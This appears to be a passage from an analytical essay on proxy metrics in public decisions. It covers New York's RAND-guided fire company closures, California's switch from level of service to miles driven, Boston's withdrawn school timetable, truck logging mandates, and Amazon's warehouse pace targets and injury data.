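Flood puts more of the blame on the officials who used the model. According to The Markup's report of his account, they often skipped a recommended closure if influential people lived nearby, and closed more companies in areas that had already lost some. *The Fires Next Time*, a review of Flood's book in New Politics, adds that the fire chief, John O'Hagan, had RAND redesign its models to compare companies in poor neighbourhoods with one another. Such a comparison always produces a candidate for closure, because some company in any group has a better response time than the rest, however overworked they all are.

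Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe disputes much of this in her critique, *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*. She defends the chief and objects that Flood cites no memo or statement in which O'Hagan or his staff explained a closure. She is partisan, but she catches real errors. Flood wrote that one Bronx census tract had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. Census tables show 836 housing units there in 1970 and 1,009 in 1980. By Wolfe's own count, however, 38 other Bronx tracts lost at least half their housing.

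Wolfe also shows why counts of closures differ. In 1972, for example, the department disbanded a second ladder company and organised a new one at the same address. She finds that the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977, but those totals include companies the city added in the late 1960s, so they are little help in judging protection after 1972. She more usefully reports that the department lost 19% of its workforce in the fiscal crisis but only 7% of its fire companies. Without RAND, the city would still have made deep cuts, though perhaps elsewhere.

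The historian Bench Ansfield blames landlords for the fires. Ansfield's *Born in Flames* (2025), reviewed in Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*, describes a federal programme that kept fire insurance available in poor neighbourhoods. Owners could insure a building for far more than anyone would pay for it. One landlord bought a Bronx building for $5,000, insured it for more than 50 times that, and hired a handyman to burn it with 17 families inside, but the handyman botched the job.

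Ansfield and Flood disagree about how common arson was. The Markup gives Flood's figure as less than 7% of fires, while Ansfield counts 13,752 verified arsons in buildings in 1976, or about 24% of that year's building fires. Part of the gap exists because investigators examined so few fires. Wolfe cites a fire chief who said in 1977 that investigators had confirmed 3,600 to 4,600 arsons a year, which is 6% to 9% of building fires in the mid-1970s, but who thought the true share was 25% to 40%. None of these figures separates fires set by landlords from those set by tenants, vandals and people with a grudge.

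Ansfield's best evidence is the buildings that did not burn. Fires left public housing almost untouched, although the same fire companies protected it. Those buildings were generally newer and more fire-resistant, which may explain some of the difference. But the arson wave also spared thousands of apartments that the city had taken over from landlords who owed taxes, and many of those still had tenants. Slow fire engines can't explain why ownership mattered so much. The closures could still have made each fire more destructive, whoever lit it.

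### Do longer responses mean worse fires?

RAND eventually tested its proxy in *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), which covers 115,000 building fires in New York from 1968 to 1970. A fire counted as serious if it destroyed more than 15% of the contents. Between 3% and 7% of fires were already serious when the department sent help. In wooden and other non-fireproof buildings, the share that were serious on arrival typically rose by about 5 percent for each extra mile of response distance.

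Fires are more likely to be serious when the fire company is farther away, but the effect looks small. In the invented district, closing three companies lengthens the average trip by 0.08 miles. If 50 in 1,000 fires were serious before the closures, a proportional increase of 5% per mile would add 0.2 serious fires per 1,000. If RAND meant five percentage points per mile, the closures would add about four. The proportional reading is more likely, since RAND expresses its other differences that way.

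This weakens the claim that a few extra seconds of driving burned down the Bronx, but it doesn't show that the closures were harmless. The fires in the study predate the closures, and the study measured damage when firefighters arrived, so it missed the effects of smaller crews and late reinforcements. If the closures did great harm, it was probably on nights when companies were already out on other calls. Walker mentions summer evenings in Brooklyn with 20 or 25 alarms in progress at once.

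In a more recent case, London's fire brigade closed ten stations in 2014 and cut 552 firefighters to save almost £29 million. The Open Data Institute had forecast that the average response time across London would rise by only 3 seconds, from 5 minutes 34 seconds to 5 minutes 37, with larger increases near the closed stations. In *London's burning*, Taylor (2016) mapped responses to house and flat fires in small areas before and after the closures, adjusting for the time of day, weekends and the stations nearby. In some of the areas where responses had slowed, Taylor reports no problem before the closures, but afterwards the brigade met its six-minute target for only about half of calls.

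Taylor compared a reassuring average with what happened locally, a comparison New Yorkers could also have used in 1972. But Taylor's outcome measure was still response time. Taylor notes that researchers would have to link fire records to ambulance, hospital and damage data to learn whether anyone died or lost more property as a result.

### Which claims survive

New York's fire crisis began before the closures. Alarms had nearly doubled by 1968, and the Wallaces themselves date the contagious spread of fires to that year. Citywide deaths did not rise after the cuts, either. Wolfe reports 310 civilian deaths in 1970 and 245 in 1975, when there were more fires. But deaths are a poor measure of lost housing, because about 30% of the Bronx's building fires in 1975 were in vacant or partly vacant, run-down buildings.

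The criticism of the method is better supported. A rule that evens out response times tends to remove companies from places that have many of them because they have many fires. The department adopted the rule before anyone had measured how much a minute's difference in response time mattered. A similar pattern of closures appeared decades later. Thomson found that 21 of 26 closures carried out in 2003 or proposed in 2011 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. In 2011 the department used simple comparisons of average response times, without RAND's formulas. The choice of measure therefore seems to matter more than the use of a computer.

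It is still unclear how much the closures added to the destruction. Records of individual fires from 1968 to 1978 could narrow the range, if enough survive. Researchers would compare damage in areas that lost a company with damage in similar areas that kept theirs, especially when several fires burned at once. The 1972 closures are the best place to start because they came before the crew cuts, although the department also began sending fewer companies to some alarms that month. Outcomes in the other cities that adopted RAND's models would help too, since the Bronx is known for its bad outcome and may not be typical.

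Testing Flood's charge of political selection would require different records, because the model's original list of closures must be compared with the list the department carried out. Wolfe points to the court files from lawsuits in 1972 and 1974, in which fire officials explained their choices under oath. Measuring landlord arson would require matching insurance payouts to owners and to the buildings' values. Ansfield remarks that arson "often erases its own archive", and many of those records may never have existed.

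## Planning objectives that were changed or abandoned

California used to judge the transport effects of new development by traffic delay and now judges them by how much people drive, so one can compare its decisions under the two measures. The comparison is only partial for Boston, where the school district published a new timetable in December 2017 and withdrew it two weeks later. One can compare the two timetables on paper, but no pupil ever followed the new one. New York's fire department kept response time as its measure, so nobody can compare its closures with the ones it would have made under another objective.

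### Grading a junction by delay

Level of service (LOS) is a grade from A to F for how freely traffic moves. American engineers have used it since the 1960s. At a junction with traffic lights, the grade usually depends on the average delay per vehicle. Up to 10 seconds is an A, up to 20 a B, up to 35 a C, up to 55 a D and up to 80 an E. Anything longer is an F.

Suppose 1,500 cars and 30 buses pass through a junction in an hour. The cars carry 1,800 people and the buses carry 1,200. Cars and buses both wait 50 seconds on average, so the junction gets a D. The city then turns one lane into a bus lane, after which cars wait 60 seconds and buses wait 15. The average delay per vehicle is now (1,500 × 60 + 30 × 15) / 1,530, or about 59 seconds, and the grade drops to E. But the average delay per person is (1,800 × 60 + 1,200 × 15) / 3,000, or 42 seconds, 8 seconds less than before. The grade gets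 worse because it is based on the average per vehicle, in which a bus carrying 40 people counts the same as a car carrying one.

A bicycle lane fares even worse, since the average excludes cyclists and the lane counts only as space taken from cars. When Portland, Oregon, sought help with a replacement, it wrote that its standards "focus only on motor vehicle levels of service", according to Streetsblog LA's *Did CA Tip the Scales Against LOS* (2013).

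Grading junctions by delay can discourage housing near shops. Suppose a city treats any grade below D as damage. A block of flats in the centre raises the delay at a junction from 50 seconds to 56, which lowers the grade from D to E. An identical block built five years earlier, when the delay was 44 seconds, raised it to 50 and passed. Houses on the edge of town might raise the delay at a quiet junction from 12 seconds to 18, which is still a B. The developer of the flats therefore has to deal with congestion that earlier development mostly caused, and could avoid this by building where the roads are empty.

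In California, a bad level of service (LOS) grade had legal consequences. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires cities and counties to study the environmental effects of most large projects before approving them. If an effect is significant, they must reduce it where feasible, generally at the developer's expense. *SB 743 Implementation by Local Governments for Land Use Projects* (Volker, Hosseinzade and Handy, 2023) reports that LOS was the main test for transport effects from at least the late 1990s. Because LOS defined the harm as delay to drivers, the usual remedies were wider roads, turning lanes and new signals.

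Public transport projects had to pass the same test. San Francisco's environmental report on a rapid bus line along Van Ness Avenue found that delay to drivers was the only harm the city could not offset. According to an account quoted in Planetizen's *The Many Benefits of 'Level of Service' Reform*, the project's preparatory phase, including the report, took six years and cost $7.6 million. LOS was responsible for only part of the time and cost, because the city would have needed an environmental report under any metric.

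### California switches to miles driven

Governor Jerry Brown signed Senate Bill 743 in September 2013. The state's rules under the law replaced LOS in environmental review with vehicle miles travelled (VMT), the amount of driving that a project generates. The switch became compulsory in July 2020. The state recommends that new homes and offices generate at least 15% less driving per person than the existing average. If people in a region drive 20 miles a day on average, the limit is 17. The flats in the centre would pass if their residents drove 12 miles a day, and the houses on the edge would fail if theirs drove 28.

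Many projects can skip the analysis. According to the California Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation's *SB 743 Frequently Asked Questions*, these include affordable housing, homes within half a mile of public transport or in neighbourhoods where people already drive little, and housing projects that generate fewer than 110 trips a day. The office estimates that over half of the state's development could qualify.

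It also says that a VMT analysis takes 80% less time and money than an LOS analysis. One consultant told Volker and colleagues that their firm charged 20% less on average for the new analysis. Another interviewee said that analysis and remedies together, in urban areas, cost 5% or 10% of what they used to. These figures can all be right, because much of the saving probably comes from not having to rebuild junctions. A planner in a large city said remedies under LOS could involve relocating a water main or a fire hydrant. But the estimates come from a few practitioners and from the state office that promoted the change, and nobody seems to have checked them against the recorded costs of finished projects.

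Every city and county for which Volker and colleagues found information still graded junctions by level of service (LOS) outside environmental review, partly because voters notice congestion. These local studies often cover three or four junctions, where an environmental report might have covered 30. But one interviewee pointed out that a city opposed to growth can keep using LOS to make building "just as difficult as it has been".

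San Jose provides some evidence that the new metric changed where people build. In *Environmental Policies from Ambition to Action*, Hosseinzade (2025) compared housing projects that the city permitted before and after the switch, and found a shift towards areas where people drive less. SB 743's supporters wanted this shift, but it is hard to know how much of it the metric caused. California has passed many other laws since 2018 to speed up housing in developed areas, and its Department of Housing and Community Development credits the state's streamlining measures with nearly 45,000 approved homes. Comparing cities with and without VMT limits would not isolate the metric's effect either. In Hosseinzade's survey of 133 cities and counties, having environmental advocates on the planning staff raised the odds of adopting a limit more than thirtyfold, and such places might have steered homes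 towards transit without one.

The new metric can reverse the old result for transport projects. A bus lane no longer counts as harmful because it slows cars, whereas widening a road may count as harmful because extra space for cars tends to attract extra driving, which planners call induced travel. There is less evidence on whether agencies have built different projects as a result. Forecasts of induced travel also depend on the tool used. METRO Magazine quotes a study warning that one calculator could give misleading results because it uses fixed values for how strongly driving responds to new road space.

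### What the new metric misses

Like the bus operator's travel-time total, VMT leaves out the trips people give up. The state treats low VMT as a sign that jobs and services are close by. That is often true, but a neighbourhood can also have low VMT because its residents cannot afford cars and are stuck at home.

The loudest complaints come from suburbs and rural areas. State Senator Anna Caballero said that the change had "severely penalized housing projects throughout the state", according to Streetsblog California's *Attempt to Undermine VMT Rules Becomes a Bill to Study Their Use Instead* (2024). One of Volker and colleagues' interviewees likewise saw no readily available solution for places that need homes but where people drive a lot. The state replies that a city can still approve a project with unavoidable effects. The metric is arguably working as intended here, since people in remote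 houses do drive more. But it does not measure how badly a place needs the houses, so somebody has to weigh that separately.

How much people drive is also hard to measure. Rachel Strangeway and Zack Subin compared several models for the Terner Center's *Aligning Housing with Climate Goals* (2025). The state's model put 40% of Los Angeles residents in low-driving areas, while a model based on mobile-phone data put 62% there, according to California YIMBY's *How California makes it harder to build homes where people drive less*. California YIMBY campaigns for more housing, so it has an interest in the higher figure. Whether a neighbourhood qualifies also depends on the baseline. A neighbourhood where people drive 14 miles a day fails if the regional average is 16, because the limit is then 13.6, or 15% below the average. It would pass easily against a statewide average of 20. Qualifying is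 therefore harder in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people drive less than in most regions.

Electric cars weaken the link between miles driven and exhaust fumes. Streetsblog SF's opinion article *Why Affordable Housing Doesn't Offset Vehicle Miles Traveled* (2026) suggests that vehicle miles traveled (VMT) may no longer be a reliable proxy for tailpipe emissions. Electric cars still crash and shed particles from tyres and brakes, so the weaker link matters less if one also cares about those harms. Few cities find out whether their forecasts were right. Volker and colleagues obtained information on 274 cities and counties, and only 18 gave substantive directions for monitoring whether measures to reduce driving had worked. A city traffic engineer called the values "theoretical instead of measured".

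The rules are still changing. In 2025 an appeal court rejected San Diego County's rules for excusing small projects and projects in built-up areas from analysis, according to the law firm Coblentz Law. That year the legislature also passed Assembly Bill 130, which created a statewide mitigation programme. Developers previously had few ways to offset the driving their projects cause. Under guidance from June 2026, they can pay a fee that the state will use to finance affordable housing, as Snell & Wilmer's *California Issues Final Guidance for AB 130’s Statewide VMT Mitigation Program* (2026) explains. Nossaman objects in *CEQA Reform is Here* that the law does nothing to keep such costs from making housing more expensive. A researcher told Northeastern Global News (2026) that cities hesitate to use VMT because developers might sue and planners have too little data to back up their demands.

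### Boston's school timetable

A school bus can serve several schools in one morning if they start at different times. If three schools all start at 8:30, the district may need three times as many buses. For decades, Boston had wanted to change its school start times but could not find an affordable way to do it.

In 2017, Dimitris Bertsimas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin designed an algorithm for Boston's school bus routes that took 50 buses off the road. They then extended it to school start times. According to Joi Ito's *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, the district wanted to spend no more on buses, and preferably less. It wanted teenagers to start later, because early starts may harm their health, and young children to get home before dark. It also wanted to give priority to special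 education and correct a timetable that was unfair mainly to poorer families. This objective included much more than the traffic engineers' average delay.

The following figures for the old and proposed timetables come from WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) and GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017).

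| | Old timetable | Proposed timetable |
|---|---|---|
| High schools starting after 8:00 | 27% | 94% |
| White elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 10% | just under half |
| Black elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 31% | just under half |
| Latino elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 27% | just under half |

Superintendent Tommy Chang presented the last three rows as a gain in fairness. The gap between the groups almost vanishes, but only because early starts become more common in every group, including among Black and Latino children. The gap would also have shrunk if every child in the city had started at 7:15. However, these rows leave out dismissal times, and the plan sharply reduced the number of young children who left school after 4:00.

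Under the plan, seventeen schools, mostly for younger children, would have opened at least two hours earlier. The Mendell Elementary School would have let its pupils out at 1:55 instead of 4:10. Patrick Banfield, a lawyer with a son there, said that both parents worked and that after-school care could cost families thousands of dollars more. Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother of five, told the School Committee that she already couldn't afford after-school programmes. At the Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside everyone else, the day would have started at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Roy Karp's three-year-old daughter, who was fed overnight through a tube, needed almost two hours to get ready. The district had promised to make exceptions for schools like hers.

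The district had surveyed families and received more than 10,000 replies. Most preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30. Officials could learn from the replies which times were popular, but not how hard an unpopular time would be on a particular family. Bus and enrolment records wouldn't show which families had a grandmother free at two o'clock, either. But some of the omitted factors were easy to measure. The district already had the old and new times for each school, so it could calculate the size of each change. Ito reports that the team could have added constraints to prevent extreme results such as a 1:30 finish, though these might have required more buses or fewer late-starting high schools.

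A petition against the plan gathered more than 8,000 signatures, according to Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All*. Chang withdrew the timetable on 22 December. He wrote in a letter that the timetable would have met the district's academic goal but had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* prints the letter in full.

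### Knowledge or privilege?

Ito had sided with the protesters and helped to edit a newspaper article that criticised the city's handling of the plan. He changed his mind after meeting the MIT team. They showed him a photograph of the protesting parents, nearly all of whom were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the district's school population. He concluded that many of the objectors were defending good start times that the old timetable had given them to the disadvantage of other families. Those who stood to gain probably followed the plan less closely, and people rarely demonstrate in support of a bus schedule. Ito believed the protest had stopped what could have been the first real improvement in decades.

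A serious objection to treating protest as evidence of proxy failure is that people choose whether to sign petitions and attend evening meetings, and they are more likely to do so if they have spare time and something to lose. The old timetable also imposed burdens, but families had arranged their lives around them, so no crowd protested against them in December 2017. The teachers' union welcomed the withdrawal but acknowledged that it was difficult news for schools that started at 9:30 and finished after 4:10. Judging a plan only by how much worse it makes things than they are today, as in Neth's actual proxy loss, uses today's distribution as the baseline, however unfair it is.

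However, the protesters weren't a representative sample of parents, nor were those in one photograph representative of all objectors, and Ito heard about the plan's fairness from its designers. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan, together with two other groups. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the three groups argued that parents of colour more often had low-wage jobs with little flexibility, so an equal share of early finishes would hurt them more. If extra childcare costs $20 a day, a 180-day school year costs $3,600, which is 2.4% of a $150,000 income and 12% of a $30,000 income. The groups supported later starts for high schools, so they were not simply defending the old timetable.

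Banfield and Rodriguez raised much the same problem. Each knew something about collecting children and paying for care that the timetable left out, and each had an interest in the outcome. An accurate objection can still protect an advantage, so confirming that it is true doesn't show how much weight it deserves. To judge that, the district would have needed to know how the old timetable burdened the families who didn't protest, in as much detail as the protesters gave about the new one. A survey of preferred start times could not provide this, because nearly everyone wanted the same half hour.

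*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a paper on software for this kind of problem, attributes the failure to people in Boston feeling left out of the process. The district had held meetings as well as its survey, but parents saw the trade-offs only after officials had chosen among them. In San Francisco, Delarue and Martin worked with Zhen Lian of Yale and let officials tick requirements in a spreadsheet and get a new timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. The researchers aimed for timetables that were "good enough" and kept bus costs under control. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, reports that the San Francisco district chose new times in 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year on buses.

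San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. A state law required later starts, and the city's pupils were learning from home during the pandemic, so families had fewer routines to disrupt. A year after the change, a survey suggested that most elementary school parents and staff approved. A majority could approve even if the new times had made life much harder for a few families, as the early finish would have for Rodriguez in Boston.

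## Safety and injury data from workplaces run on measured output

Boston had no record of how earlier finishes would have harmed families like Rodriguez's. American employers, however, must record most work injuries that need more than first aid, and the authorities record truck crashes and driving offences. Researchers can therefore check what happened to safety while a different measure was being enforced, such as hours at the wheel or items picked per hour.

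### Truck drivers' hours and speed

US rules generally let truckers drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day. The limit is meant to prevent crashes caused by tiredness, so keeping to it is a proxy for safe driving. Drivers used to keep paper logs, which were easy to falsify. From December 2017, the federal government required most interstate carriers to use electronic logging devices, which record driving time from the engine. It had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

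Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested this in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, using crash records and data from about four million roadside inspections. They compared carriers of different sizes because the mandate changed little for most large fleets, which already had the devices, while many small firms and owner-operators (drivers who own their trucks) had to give up paper logs.

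Drivers complied with the hours rules much more often after the mandate. But citations for unsafe driving rose among carriers of every size, most of all among small and medium-sized carriers that had not used the devices before. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that crashes rose by 11.6% for owner-operators and by 9% for carriers with 2 to 20 trucks. Crashes also rose for most other groups, but not for the very largest fleets.

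This is probably because most of these drivers are paid by the mile. Suppose a driver earns 50 cents a mile and averages 55 miles an hour, covering 605 miles in 11 hours. If loading and waiting take up four hours of the 14-hour day, the driver has only ten hours left to drive and loses 55 miles, or $27.50. With a paper log, the driver could have driven the extra hour and hidden it. With an electronic one, the only way to earn the money back is to average 60.5 miles an hour. Paying by the hour would remove the reason to hurry, and is roughly the policy that follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model when an employer can measure output but can't measure how careful workers are.

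Comparing carriers by size rules out causes that affected them all alike, such as a bad winter, but not causes that mattered more to small firms. For instance, if a busy freight market led owner-operators to take on more work, their crashes could have risen even without the mandate. Inspectors might also have spent less time reading paper logs and more time catching speeders, which could explain some of the extra citations but not the crashes.

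The devices did improve what they measured, and Scott and colleagues note that earlier research found the same for other kinds of electronic monitoring. The mandate may well have prevented some crashes caused by fatigue, only for speeding to cancel out the benefit. Balthrop said only that it "did not immediately achieve its goal", which does not rule out a later improvement, for example if customers stopped keeping drivers waiting. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the government could not confirm that safety had improved.

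### How Amazon tracks pace

Amazon's warehouses are harder to study because the company holds most of the data. The fullest public account is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), written by the majority staff of the Senate's labour committee (HELP) under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. They interviewed 135 workers, who had volunteered and so weren't a representative sample. Amazon gave the committee 285 documents, nearly half of which were training materials for first-aid staff.

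Amazon measures the pace of workers at computer stations in three ways. *Rate* is the number of tasks per hour. Workers in one packing job reported an expected rate of 600, or one package every six seconds. *Takt time* is the average number of seconds between scans. One worker had to keep it to 13 seconds over the whole shift, including time spent stretching, using the toilet or dealing with a broken machine. *Unknown idle time* is time away from the task without a reason the company accepts. One worker said he or she had spent 48 idle minutes on several trips to the toilet in a million-square-foot warehouse. The manager excused 14 minutes and issued a written warning for the other 34.

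Amazon denies having fixed quotas. It compares workers with others who do the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5% may face discipline. Amazon argues that this is reasonable because it asks only for what the vast majority of a site's workers already achieve. But there is always a slowest 5%, so if everyone speeds up to avoid a warning, the same share of them still risks one. In 2020 the system limited this effect by flagging only those who were also at or below half the expected rate, but the committee could not establish whether that condition still applied.

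### What Amazon's own analysts found

In the first months of the pandemic, injuries at Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level. The company set up a team called Project Soteria to find out why. The team analysed over 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees across 28 weeks, and tested 42 variables.

Injuries were more common where workers handled more items per hour and lifted more weight in total. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. The team also concluded that Amazon had helped by temporarily suspending discipline for low speed and giving workers more time off during the pandemic. For an average full-time worker, each extra 15 hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of reporting an injury.

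The team asked to keep the pause in discipline and to test more generous time off. Senior managers refused both and asked for measures that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". The team then suggested flagging the slowest 3% instead of the slowest 5%. Amazon adopted the 3% threshold in October 2020 but later returned to 5%.

After the refusal, the team turned to a different problem: how to maximize the rate while keeping the likelihood of injury below a set limit. For workers who pick items from robotic shelves, the team calculated that the rate could rise from 282 an hour to 341 with no increase in injuries, provided that Amazon also hired many more people, issued more warnings and increased unpaid time off more than sixfold. The committee found no sign that Amazon adopted this plan. A limit set at the current injury rate would only have kept that rate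 from rising, and it was already high.

A second team, Project Elderwand, looked for the number of picks at which the risk to the lower back becomes excessive. It proposed a limit of 1,940 in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. The average was 2,398. The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal injury by 19.1%, which looks doubtful. The number of picks would fall by exactly the same percentage, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion. It also estimated that every extra 100 picks raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, 458 fewer picks would reduce the risk by only about 3% to 4%. The two estimates may refer to different injuries, but the benefit could be much smaller than 19.1%.

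The Elderwand team wanted the tracking software to enforce the limit on picks by not assigning work to anyone going too fast until they had taken a break. Amazon ran a trial that was designed mainly to measure disruption and was too small to measure injuries. It then dropped the idea, saying that the software could not enforce the limit. That is a reason to fix the software or lower the expected rate, but it is little evidence about whether fewer picks would prevent back injuries.

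### A dispute about cause and effect

In 2022 Project Soteria, an internal Amazon team, proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new robotic shelf arrived at a worker's station. Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the analysis. Core AI found no statistically significant causal effect of speed on injuries. Faster workers had fewer injuries in its data, and those who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty".

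Core AI acknowledged a serious weakness in this comparison. It could not follow individuals over time, so it could not tell whether working slowly led to injuries or resulted from them. One worker told the committee that he used to make 212 picks an hour and could manage only 55 after injuring his shoulder. Core AI also had data on how fast people worked but not on how fast Amazon expected them to work, and it conceded that a high target might make people rush.

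Some of Project Soteria's results also leave cause and effect unclear. A worker with a sore back may slow down, receive a warning and then report the injury, in which case the warning didn't cause it. An economist from Core AI testified that Soteria had failed to control for other factors, and isolating the effect of one policy in the spring of 2020 is hard because so much changed at once. A third team found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at one type of robotic warehouse, but a weak one or none at several other types of site.

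Amazon could have settled much of this by adding the gap at some randomly chosen sites and comparing their injuries with those at the rest. Core AI recommended against running Soteria's pilot, and Amazon cancelled it. The company instead tested more frequent safety meetings for new workers and concluded that these reduced musculoskeletal injuries. An earlier pilot at one Washington warehouse had moved pickers to another job for at least a quarter of each shift. Their musculoskeletal injuries fell by half, and their picking rate dropped from 300 to 260 an hour before rising above its original level. This is the most encouraging result in the documents because it suggests that improving safety need not reduce output much, but it comes from a single site over about three months.

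### Amazon's injury rate and what to compare it with

The usual injury rate is the number of recordable cases multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a warehouse with 130 cases in 4 million hours has a rate of 6.5 per 100 workers. The Senate HELP Committee used company filings and official averages to calculate these rates:

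| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with over 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon said that its injury rate fell 28% between 2019 and 2023, which is about right. But 2019 was an unusually bad year, and the rate hardly changed from 2020 to 2023.

The right-hand column is the benchmark Amazon prefers, because the warehouses it includes in this comparison have 1,400 employees on average. The committee objects that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses have more than 1,000. A bigger problem is that those 168 employ nearly 80% of everyone who works in US warehouses of that size, so the benchmark mostly reflects Amazon's own rate. If Amazon's large sites had a rate of 6 and everyone else's had a rate of 3, the benchmark would be 5.4, and Amazon would look only slightly worse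 than average. The average for US warehouses of all sizes was 4.8 in 2023, and by the committee's calculation Amazon's rate was nearly double that of other companies' warehouses in each year from 2017. Comparing warehouses of all sizes is also imperfect, because large warehouses tend to have higher rates and may do different work.

Amazon's safety record is still disputed in more recent figures. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure To Deliver* (2025), from a coalition of unions, puts Amazon's overall injury rate for 2024 at 6.0, and its warehouse rate 66% above that of other companies' warehouses. The same group calculates in *‘Get back to work’* that Amazon employed 39% of US warehouse workers that year and accounted for 56% of their serious injuries, which implies a serious injury rate about twice that of other warehouse employers. Amazon reports that its worldwide recordable injury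 rate fell 43% in the six years to 2025, and its rate of injuries causing at least a day off work fell 70%. In 2025, US private employers as a whole reported their fewest injuries and illnesses since at least 2003, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Private Employers Report Lowest Injury and Illness Count in Federal Records* (2026), but part of the drop came from a 67.6% fall in respiratory illness, which has little to do with physical strain at work.

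Injury rates are proxies too, and a company can improve them without making work safer. An injury may not count as lost time if the worker gets light duties the next day. An injury that needs only first aid is not recordable, and the committee accuses Amazon's on-site clinics of keeping injured workers away from doctors. Amazon denies this and says a federal investigation of its records found only small clerical errors. Injury rates also depend on the denominator. If a faster pace raised output per hour by 20% and injuries per hour by 10%, injuries per parcel would fall by about 8%, although workers would face more risk in each shift.

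### Amazon's reply and the rulings

Amazon calls Project Soteria inaccurate and says it never used the paper. Its main argument is that deliveries have become faster since 2019 while injuries have fallen, contrary to what the committee's theory predicts. But Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to moving goods closer to customers and cutting out intermediate steps. If so, delivery speed reveals little about how fast warehouse employees have to work, and the argument doesn't test whether a faster pace causes injuries. Amazon makes a stronger point when it notes that the 135 interviewees are a tiny fraction of its more than 800,000 US employees.

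Amazon has also done well in court. Washington State had cited three of its warehouses for dangerous repetition and pace, but Judge Stephen Pfeifer dismissed the citations in July 2024 after a long hearing. Washington Retail's *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024) reports that he found Amazon's safety programmes robust and saw no substantial link between high injury rates and specific jobs. The Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* reports that the state's appeals board upheld the decision that autumn and that the state said it would appeal to a higher court. By Amazon's account, federal regulators then withdrew all but one of their ergonomic citations in a settlement.

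Pfeifer's ruling deserves weight because he heard weeks of evidence from both sides, including experts, and the Senate staff did not. But he had to decide whether the state had proved that the pace was hazardous, and its failure to do so doesn't establish that the pace was safe. Workers at a New York warehouse have won a state investigation since the ruling, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*, and several states have passed laws on warehouse quotas.

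### Robots and two kinds of injury

In a robotic warehouse, robots bring shelves to workers, who stand at a station instead of walking the aisles. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, were 40% lower with robots, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Less severe injuries were 77% higher, according to Humanoid Liability's *Warehouse Robot Injuries*. That legal-information site suggests that walking between shelves used to give workers' muscles time to recover.

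Whether robots made these warehouses safer depends on how one weighs severe injuries against minor ones. Suppose a warehouse without robots has 10 severe injuries and 40 minor ones a year. With robots, it would have 6 severe and about 71 minor. The total rises from 50 to 77, but the change is still an improvement if a severe injury is worse than about eight minor ones. A broken hip is probably worse than eight sprains that heal in a week, but it may not be if many of the minor injuries turn into chronic pain.

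All the warehouses belong to Amazon, so differences between companies can't explain why those with robots had fewer severe injuries but more minor ones. However, Amazon chose where to put the robots, and the sites with them may differ in age, size and the goods they handle. Output also tends to be higher at sites with robots, and can be two to four times as high according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). The study therefore can't easily separate the effect of the robots from that of the faster pace. A warehouse that kept the robots but slowed the rate at which shelves reach workers might still have fewer severe injuries while avoiding some of the minor ones.

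Cruder comparisons of Amazon's robotic sites with its other sites conflict. Robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, a rate over 54% higher than at the other sites, according to union figures in OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*. Amazon says that its robotic sites had lower rates than the others in 2022. Neither comparison adjusts for differences between the sites, and "serious" in the union figures may cover injuries that Burtch and his co-authors would class as minor.

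Software can also reduce strain when someone includes strain in its objective. Amazon says its algorithms now direct workers to store and pick items between shoulder and mid-thigh height, and that this has reduced cumulative force by an average of 5% on the lower back and 7% on the shoulder. Those figures do not measure injuries. According to Project Elderwand's numbers, the average picker would still have had to make about a fifth fewer picks to stay within the proposed limit.

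## Field experiments on local knowledge and human overrides

Amazon's Elderwand team wanted software to slow down workers who were going too fast. Usually, though, a person corrects the software by overriding its order, route, price or schedule. That person may have information the system lacks, but may also be mistaken or have their own interests.

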